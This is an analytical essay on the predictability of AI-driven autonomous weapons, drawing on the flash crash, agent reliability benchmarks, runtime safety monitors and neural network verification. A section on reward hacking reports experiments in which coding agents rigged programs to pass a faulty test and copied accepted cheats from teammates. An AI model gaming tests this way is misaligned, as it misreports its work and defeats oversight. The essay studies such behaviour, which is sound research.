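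The selling program responded to this extra volume by selling faster. For example, if 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 4,500 in the next. If traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, it would aim to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had arrived.

The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their prices began to recover. But the fall had already spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, which was sensible for any one firm. But so many firms paused that some shares had almost no buyers left, and many trades went through at a penny a share or less.

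*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared the futures trading that day with the three days before and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the collapse as they had before it. Their software had not malfunctioned or adopted a new strategy. In the 2010 speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman, an SEC adviser, explained that the large order changed what other participants did over several minutes, and that their reactions then affected others. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

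The analogy with weapons holds for how the crash arose. The selling program followed a rule that anyone could understand, and its owner could have calculated its response to any trading volume. But the owner could not foresee the volume, because it depended on other firms' software. Opposing armies are in a worse position, since each keeps its software secret and neither can test its own against the other's.

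Two rival navies could each program a patrol boat with a simple rule. One boat switches on its targeting radar whenever a foreign boat comes within three kilometres, and the other fires on any boat that points a targeting radar at it. Each rule looks defensive, but together they could turn a navigation error into an attack within seconds, even without advanced AI. The flash crash therefore supports Aguirre's concern about speed and interaction, but not the claim that better AI makes the problem worse. A smarter selling program might have detected the falling price and slowed down. Experiments on groups of AI agents are better evidence about the effect of capability.

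The analogy is weaker when it comes to stopping the event and dealing with its consequences. An exchange could halt trading for everyone, and after the market closed the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. Nobody has that authority over two opposing militaries, and the damage from an explosion can't be reversed. Finding out what happened would also be harder. Berman reported that the SEC took three months to assemble its data on share trading, with the exchanges' cooperation, whereas each navy in the example would probably have only its own boat's records.

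Physical weapons have some limits that trading software lacks. Most munitions explode only once and need time to reach a target, whereas traders can resell the same contract thousands of times. A clash can also end without spreading unless commanders, or software with authority over many weapons, order further attacks. A critic replying to Aguirre's post argued that incidents are less likely to escalate when fewer people die at the start. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how political leaders will respond, and it does not make the weapons themselves easier to predict.

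### Which weapons can escape the pressure

Contrary to Aguirre's third step, secrecy can make a weapon fully predictable to its owner but completely unpredictable to its enemy. In the pursuit game, the commander can toss a coin before launch for each of the next hundred encounters and load the list of results into the interceptor. The commander can then look up every move in advance, while an attacker without the list still gets through only half the time.

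This works for behaviour that an army can fix beforehand, such as patrol routes, search patterns and the timing of turns, but not for responses to events that nobody anticipated. It also gives less protection to learned recognisers. If the enemy captures an interceptor, the army can write a new list in minutes, but a captured recogniser may reveal blind spots that every copy in service shares.

The enemy may not even need to capture a weapon to learn how to fool it. Wang and colleagues' attacker, trained only against KataGo, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But a Go expert on the team learned the ring trick from game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot that the team did not run. An enemy could practise on a public image recogniser that resembles the one in the weapon. Secrecy therefore protects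 a weapon best when an army uses it rarely and its software has little in common with public models, and this protection weakens as the enemy sees more of the weapon.

Designers can also limit randomness to how a weapon moves. A missile can weave unpredictably towards a fixed target ship, and its commander has little reason to care about each turn. This suits weapons that already have a specific target, and interceptors in airspace that contains only hostile missiles. In that airspace, the choice of target can also be random because every target is valid. A defence gun, for example, could vary which incoming missile it shoots first so that the enemy cannot exploit a fixed order.

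Random movement cannot be kept separate from targeting when a weapon searches for targets as it moves. If a munition chooses at random between two valleys, its route affects which vehicles it finds and attacks, so the commander would have to check both valleys before launch. A fixed targeting rule can also be exploited. An enemy who knows what the recogniser looks for can build decoys, as armies in current wars already do, or disguise a real target as something the weapon will ignore.

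The third reply is that many targets, such as bridges, do not adapt. Tseng and colleagues' finding about fixed attacks suggests that developers can prepare a system well for conditions that stay the same. This applies to strikes on fixed structures and, within one engagement, to weapons used against missiles on a set course. But autonomous weapons are most useful against targets that move or hide, and those targets usually have crews who learn. A tank does not change during a two-minute attack, but its crew may weld a cage over the turret within a month.

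These replies do not cover contests between autonomous weapons that meet repeatedly, identify targets with learned software and receive updates after each encounter. Aguirre regards weapons that attack crewed military vehicles as less worrying, but adds that if such weapons work well, armies may soon replace those vehicles with uncrewed ones. More of the fighting would then be between machines, and a single software update could make a commander's knowledge of how the enemy's weapons behave out of date.

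## Experiments on whether more capable AI models behave more predictably

Researchers can give older and newer models the same tasks to measure whether a software update makes an AI system easier or harder to predict. Most experiments use general-purpose language models as agents, which carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Most autonomous weapons use much narrower software, so the results apply more directly to weapons that would plan their own actions.

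In 2024, before the current generation of models, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more instructable language models had become less reliable. The newer models more often gave a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided the question, and errors occurred at every level of difficulty, even the lowest.

### Measuring consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing models. GAIA has 165 problems for a general assistant that must browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, issuing refunds and changing bookings. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench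 tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Where they could, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers, so any remaining variation came from causes such as rounding differences in the hardware. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data the models received. After each task, they asked the model how confident it was that it had succeeded.

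They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, because an observer can't predict its next result better than chance. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, because an observer can predict their results perfectly.

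The formula distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40, while a second agent succeeds 60% of the time at every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first has an average consistency of 1 and the second only 0.04. Someone who has watched the first agent for a while knows which tasks to give it, but watching the second only lets them predict how many of the next hundred attempts will fail, not which ones.

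An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula that gave a score of zero to any task on which the five attempts did not all agree. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the researchers corrected it. Five attempts per task is still a small number. An agent that truly succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five attempts cannot split evenly between successes and failures, and some splits are lopsided by chance.

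### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy climbed steadily over two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. They define overall reliability as the average of an agent's scores for consistency, robustness to disturbances, and how well it judges its own chances of success. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

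The project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives scores for all 15 agents. Their accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. This contrast is partly due to how the researchers built the reliability score. Robustness compares an agent's accuracy under disturbance with its normal accuracy, so a weak agent can score close to 1 if it does equally badly in both conditions. Every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness, which left little room for improvement. Self-assessment scores varied far more, from 0.43 to 0.84.

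Some aspects of behaviour clearly improved. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, especially for Anthropic's Claude models. The latest models were also less likely to break rules, for example by changing a booking without permission, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Consistency improved much less. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest models in the study, were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but Princeton found them no more reliable on GAIA. Results also depended heavily on the task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

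Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from one attempt to the next because they have more ways to solve a problem. Another possible reason is that the formula counts repeated failure as consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents, so its score must come from consistent failure.

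If a model's success rate on a hard task rose from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, its consistency would fall from 0.64 to 0 and then return to 0.64. A more capable model would then be harder to predict on tasks at the edge of its ability, but easier to predict on tasks well within it. Rabanser and colleagues looked for a similar dip across GAIA's three difficulty levels, but in most models consistency rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder. However, each level contains many different tasks, which could hide a dip on individual ones.

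### Newer models on easy and difficult tasks

Experiments on models from late 2026 are more encouraging, at least for easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four, and those within a set differed only in details such as names or layout. The researchers ran each question six times and calculated how often a model would succeed on all of several attempts.

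| Model | Average success | Chance that four attempts at a question disagree | Chance that all 16 attempts at a set succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 3.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 6.4% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 13.1% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

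Among these models, the more accurate ones give more consistent results across attempts. The best model almost always gives the same result, right or wrong. If each of its 16 attempts at a set had an independent 97.8% chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 70% of the time. The actual figure is 92.4% because the model's failures are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time.

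Small models also did worse on *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), in which agents complete long chains of requests to other software. When all five attempts had to succeed, the success rates of frontier models fell by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points, while that of the small model GPT-5.4-mini fell by 26.3. This is compatible with the finding that small models can be as consistent as large ones, because the (2p − 1)² formula counts consistent failure as well as consistent success, whereas this test counts only tasks on which every attempt succeeds. A commander wants consistent success, but knowing that a machine consistently fails at a job also helps in deciding whether to withhold that job from it.

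A model's average success rate is a fair but incomplete guide to its dependability. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program video games, the ranking by single attempts closely matched the ranking by success on all five attempts, with a correlation of 0.90. But models with similar averages can differ widely in consistency. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had average success rates of 58.3% and 59.2%, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 20 attempts on 46.9% of the tasks, compared with 25.4% for Sonnet 4.6.

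Stable overall results can also hide erratic behaviour on single tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest total score from run to run of any model, but its results on individual tasks varied the most. These variations cancelled out in the total. A weapon with this pattern would be easier to predict over a whole campaign than in a single strike.

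Difficult conditions can remove much of the benefit of a better model. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares agents on ordinary tasks and on the same tasks with added hazards. The success rate of the five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, nearly twice the drop of the five weakest. The strongest models also became less consistent. The spread between attempts grew from 9 to 27 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, while it narrowed for the weakest models.

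The consistency formula can explain this pattern. Hazards move a strong model from almost always succeeding to sometimes succeeding, and a weak model from sometimes succeeding to almost always failing. The strong model is still more useful, but its predictability falls more. The hazards also changed the ranking, moving GPT-6 Astra from fifth to first and Gemini 3.8 Flash from joint third to eighth. A buyer who tested the models only in ordinary conditions would not have chosen the one that performed best with hazards.

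### Foreseeing which tasks will fail

A user who knows that a model fails on 2% of tasks would still like a warning before each failure. The model's own confidence might provide one. Rabanser and colleagues measured the calibration and discrimination of agents' confidence scores. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how often a successful task gets a higher confidence score than a failed one.

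An agent can be well calibrated but have poor discrimination. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it will fail. Recent models' calibration improved on both benchmarks, but their discrimination improved only on τ-bench and stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5.

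Discrimination matters for a weapon that attacks only when its recognition score passes a threshold. If tractors often score as high as tanks, no threshold will separate them, even if the average score matches the average accuracy.

Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on questions about images and worst on arithmetic and logic, while AI models did the reverse. Across 19 types of question, people's accuracy and models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which probably exaggerates the mismatch. Still, the result means that if a question looks easy to a person, that is only weak evidence that a model will get it right.

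Success on similar questions was not a much better predictor of whether a model would succeed. When one of the 12 best models failed any of four near-identical questions, it usually failed only one and solved the other three every time. An officer who watched a model handle three versions of a task would have had little reason to expect it to fail on the fourth.

Other models' failures were a better warning that a model would fail. On one question about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Developers and enemies could therefore both look for weak spots in a weapon's software by testing many models together.

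A model's past results can also be a poor guide to its future behavior. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports how often models rejected 30 engineering problems that had no valid solution. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. The researchers could not tell whether the company had changed the model or the model had always varied this much. An army could prevent such changes by keeping a frozen copy on the weapon, but the frozen copy might still vary this much between runs.

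### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether more capable models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. The researchers called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A share of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a share of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

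The share of error that comes from variance can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if a gun's shots land on average 3 metres to the left of the target, with a typical scatter of 1 metre, its error is 3² + 1² = 10, and variance makes up 10% of it. Engineers then reduce the average miss to 0.5 metres and the scatter to 0.7 metres. The error falls to 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74, but variance now makes up 66% of it because the bias shrank more than the scatter did.

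The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about how an AI should behave. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty alone could have produced this result. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared short and long attempts at the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate as the short ones. Telling models to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. The increase therefore appears when a model happens to reason for longer than usual, not simply when its user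 allows it more time.

The effect of model size depended on the task. On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance, as in the gun example.

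Critics objected to the word "incoherence" because the measure counts a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gives the same wrong answer to everything, and a superb model as completely incoherent if its few remaining errors are random. Others argued that the comparison of short and long attempts was inconclusive, since some questions may have more wrong answers that a long chain of reasoning can make plausible. Critics also thought the paper drew conclusions about superintelligent AI that its experiments could not support.

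Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism and revised their online summary. They now describe the relationship between intelligence and the variance share as inconsistent, and clarify that the share concerns the kind of error a model makes, not how often it makes errors.

The criticism about wording matters for weapons because a commander who wants to know where the next shot will land cares about how widely shots scatter, not what share of the error is due to scatter. The improved gun is easier to predict than the old one even though its "incoherence" is 66%, up from 10%. The results on model size are therefore weak evidence that more capable AI is less predictable.

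The results on long tasks are more worrying because, as Hägele and colleagues note, variance tends to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. They could reduce it by averaging several answers to the same question, which cuts variance in proportion to the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. A recogniser could average its scores over several camera frames before an attack, although frames of the same snow-covered tank would probably share the same error. A planner cannot use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as destroying a bridge.

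### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Experiments on single agents can miss behaviour that appears only in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent had to write a program and check it against a set of tests, one of which could be passed only with a wrong answer. The instructions told the agent to stop and report the problem if it could not complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it rigged its program to pass the faulty test, for example by making the program recognise that test and output the wrong answer.

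Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna agents. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

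Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The behaviour also carried over to a second problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. This carry-over mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

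Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

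These results undermine the assumption that errors are independent. A tester who examined single agents would expect about 7% to break the rule, but in a team the rate could be 4% or 94%, depending on what the first few agents did and how an automatic check labelled their work.

The results do not suggest that copying simply rises with capability. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, but cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

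Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that honest code could not pass. The results therefore don't estimate how often groups of agents misbehave in ordinary use. They do give military buyers a reason to test software that coordinates many drones on the whole group, including cases where one member has already broken a rule.

### How far the results apply to weapons

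A typical image-recognition system in an autonomous weapon is easier to predict than a language-model agent because it does not reason at length, follow written instructions or read messages from other systems. It also generally gives the same image the same score, so it would lack much of the variation measured in these experiments.

A recogniser in the field almost never receives the same image twice. Angle, light and background change slightly, so the experiments with reworded questions are a closer comparison than those with repeated attempts. Visual perception was also the main weakness of the newest general-purpose models. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of wrong answers to it, often because the model misjudged a position or miscounted objects. Partly hidden objects repeatedly caused failures. More reasoning helped little with such errors. When the researchers reduced the reasoning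 effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical tasks but only 3.1 points on visual ones. A specialised recogniser may do better or worse than these models, so it would need to be tested separately.

The experiments apply more directly to a weapon that uses a general-purpose model to plan a mission or assign targets to other drones. Such a weapon would work through many steps, meet obstacles and perhaps exchange messages with other agents. But a benchmark gives old and new models the same tasks, while an army may give a new model a harder job. The new model might succeed only sometimes at that job, even if it would nearly always succeed at the old one, so the commander could find the better model less predictable than the one it replaced.

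The reliability of frontier models was one of the issues in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that February that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he said such weapons might prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it must be free to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Parnell disputed who should decide how the military uses a model and did not claim that the models were reliable enough.

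None of these researchers tested a model in a weapon, but their results fit Amodei's assessment of the models available at the time. Models released in the following months still gave inconsistent results on GAIA. By late 2026 the best model was highly consistent on easy questions, which weakens the case for treating unreliability as permanent. But it still failed about one in fifty of them, and people's sense of difficulty and the model's success on near-identical questions did little to predict which ones.

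## Proofs, runtime monitors and flight tests

Aerospace engineers have long worked with controllers that can fail without warning, including human pilots. One solution is a runtime monitor, a simple, separately checked program that overrides a complex controller when the system nears a set limit. If the monitor works, an army can replace the controller with a more capable one that nobody fully understands and still know that the weapon will stay within its limits. This is the strongest engineering support for the view that a weapon can remain predictable as its AI improves, but a monitor can enforce only limits that a machine can measure.

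### How a monitor overrides a controller

Many monitors follow a design called the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), a high-performance controller normally runs the system but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A simple safe controller handles situations that could become dangerous, and a monitor switches between the two. Engineers first proposed the design for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it was running.

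On a drone, the following cycle might run many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the drone's position and speed.
2. The monitor takes the command that the main controller wants to send and calculates where it would lead.
3. If the safe controller could still rescue the drone afterwards, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the safe controller takes over.
4. Once the drone is out of danger, the monitor hands control back.

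The monitor has to check whether it can still keep the system within its limits, as well as whether the system is within them now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor should have stepped in much earlier, while the brakes could still stop the car.

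Designers also have to decide when a monitor should hand control back. Some monitors do so as soon as the danger has passed, which can make the machine switch rapidly between its two controllers. Others wait for a further condition, such as a person's approval. Waiting seems wiser when the monitor has just stopped a weapon from leaving its permitted area, because the cause may still be present.

### A drone approaching a boundary

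Suppose a drone is flying at 30 m/s straight towards the edge of its permitted area, and it can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

v² / 2a = 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m

Here v is the drone's speed and a is its braking rate. If the sensors and computer take 0.2 seconds to respond, the drone travels another 6 metres before it starts to brake. The monitor must therefore act at least 81 metres from the edge.

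This calculation uses no information about the main controller. The drone needs the same distance to stop whether it is heading for the edge because of a programming error or because a highly capable planner has found a better target on the other side. As Hobbs and colleagues pointed out, proving the monitor safe does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the proof when they change that controller.

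The result does depend on several other things:

- **Correct position.** If jamming shifts the drone's estimated position by 50 metres, the drone may stop 50 metres outside its area.
- **Working brakes.** If the drone can brake at only 4 m/s², it will cross the edge at about 17 m/s and stop 37.5 metres beyond it.
- **A correct model of the aircraft.** The figure of 81 metres assumes that the drone holds a steady speed during the delay. If its motors could be accelerating it at 4 m/s² during that time, the monitor would need about 85 metres.
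- **Final authority.** The main controller must have no way to switch off the monitor, alter its settings or send commands around it.

Engineers can allow for some errors by planning for the worst case. A monitor that assumes braking of only 4 m/s² would act at 118.5 metres, which is safer but turns the drone back sooner. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that guarantee safety for every disturbance within a stated range. But in war, an enemy will try to push disturbances outside that range, for example by sending false satellite navigation signals.

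The safe controller also has to suit the aircraft. A quadcopter can stop and hover, but a fixed-wing munition would fall if it stopped, so its safe controller might fly it in a circle inside the permitted area.

### The barrier condition

A monitor that waits until the last moment and then brakes as hard as possible gives an abrupt ride. A smoother type gradually narrows the range of commands it will accept. It requires every command to satisfy the barrier condition:

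L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
- u is the command, such as an acceleration.
- h(x) is a safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set of states, zero at its edge and negative outside.
- f and g describe how the system moves. The state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the change that would happen with no command and g(x)u is the change due to the command.
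- L_f h(x) is how fast the safety margin changes because of f.
- L_g h(x) u is how fast it changes because of the command.
- α is a function that equals zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin grows.

Under this condition, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it nears zero, and may not shrink at zero. A system that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition stays in that set.

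For the drone, let d be its distance from the edge and v its speed towards it. The margin h = d − v²/12 is the distance that would be left over if the drone braked fully. A positive u speeds the drone up and a negative u slows it down. If the designer chooses α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes:

−v − (v/6)u + 0.5h ≥ 0

At 30 m/s, and ignoring the delay, it gives these limits:

| Distance to edge | Margin h | Commands the monitor accepts |
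|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 90 m | Accelerate at up to 3 m/s², hold speed or brake |
| 135 m | 60 m | Hold speed or brake |
| 105 m | 30 m | Brake at 3 m/s² or more |
| 75 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 6 m/s² |

If the main controller's command is outside the limits, the monitor replaces it with the nearest acceptable one. At 105 metres, for example, it would replace a command to hold speed with braking at 3 m/s². Full braking always satisfies the condition while the margin is zero or more, so the drone always has at least one allowed command inside the safe set.

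### Several limits and several drones

Enforcing one limit is fairly easy, but limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the electronic boundary of its permitted area. If the design deals with the most urgent danger first, the aircraft might pull up and cross the geofence. A single monitor that considers both limits together may find a manoeuvre that respects both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. An army therefore has to know how a monitor ranks its limits before relying on any one of them.

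Groups of drones are harder still. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) discusses a version of Simplex in which each machine has its own monitor, and notes that engineers must then consider how the machines interact as well as what each one does. Suppose each of 20 drones is allowed two attacks. Every monitor could work perfectly and the group could still attack the same village 40 times. The drones could share a count to cap attacks on the village, but an enemy might jam their radio link. A cautious design would instead divide the permitted attacks among the drones before launch, so the cap holds even if they lose contact.

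### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

In the F-16 fighter, the pilot is the main controller and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the monitor. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

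In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's designers had not needed to predict when a pilot would pass out or consider why an aircraft might be diving.

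The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. A later count in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Flying an aircraft into the ground while it is still under control accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019 and, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, will eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft.

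This is good evidence that a simple monitor can protect against an unpredictable controller for years under real conditions. However, the ground is a relatively easy limit to monitor, because engineers can map it in advance and it doesn't try to deceive the aircraft.

The design's first priority was to do no harm, its second was not to interfere with the pilot, and its third was to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set the system's timing, so that it normally acts only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to begin a recovery. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

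Auto GCAS also turns off if a subsystem it relies on fails, which makes sense when a pilot is there to fly the aircraft. On an autonomous weapon, the same design would leave the main controller unsupervised, so the weapon should stop attacking if its monitor fails. Armies may resist this rule because an enemy could then stop an attack by disabling the monitor.

### Flights with AI pilots

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots. In 2023 it flew the first dogfight between an AI and a human pilot, in a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. ASDNews' *USAF Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024) reports that in less than a year the team installed its first AI pilots, held the dogfight, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

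A safety pilot is always aboard. FlightGlobal reported that, according to DARPA, the two safety pilots never had to intervene during the dogfight trials. The aircraft also has its own safety protections, which have been demonstrated over 30 years, according to the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*. Protections like these let a team change the AI often without fully trusting each new version.

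The tests have since become more demanding. In February 2026, The Aviationist reported that the X-62A had flown missile-evasion software with test pilots ready to disengage it. In April, an AI pilot used live infrared sensor data to intercept a T-38 training jet. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) adds that the developers integrated the AI and tested it on the ground in three months.

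A parallel set of flights came closer to testing a runtime monitor. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how the team installed an AI pilot from another supplier and tested improved safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler doesn't report how often the AI reached a limit or how often the rules overrode it. Those figures would matter more than the number of intercepts, because flights in which a monitor never has to act don't show that it works.

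The flights show that an AI can control a fighter using real sensors, and that a team can change its software quickly. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. In each intercept, the AI flew into position against the T-38, a target the testers had chosen. Twenty-seven intercepts are also too few to reveal rare failures. An uncrewed weapon would have no safety pilot aboard to notice dangers that nobody thought to write into a monitor, such as an aircraft behaving oddly while still inside all its limits.

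### Proving facts about a neural network

A runtime monitor does not use information about how the main controller works internally. Formal verification analyzes a network's internals to try to prove that the network will behave in a certain way for every input in a stated range, including untested inputs.

An early success in proving how neural networks behave involved ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its original version looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so developers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network has 300 internal neurons, takes in five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft, and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "strong left". In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford introduced Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks, such as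 that the network will not advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex also found an input for which one network broke a required rule.

A small network shows how such a proof can work. Its input, x, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron outputs x − 0.5 and the second outputs 0.5 − x, but each outputs zero if its result would be negative. The network adds the two outputs, and an engineer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 0.15.

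Each neuron can reach 0.1, so the simplest bound on the total is 0.2, which is too loose for the proof. The verifier then splits the range at 0.5. In each half only one neuron can be above zero, so the total cannot exceed 0.1, which completes the proof.

Each neuron that a verifier splits in this way can double the number of cases, so splitting 300 neurons can produce up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Modern tools use better bounds to rule out most of them at once.

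Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers gave ten points for a correct answer and took away 150 for a wrong one, since a false proof of safety is worse than no proof. The problems still included ACAS Xu, eight years after Reluplex, along with VGG-16, an image recogniser with about 138 million adjustable numbers.

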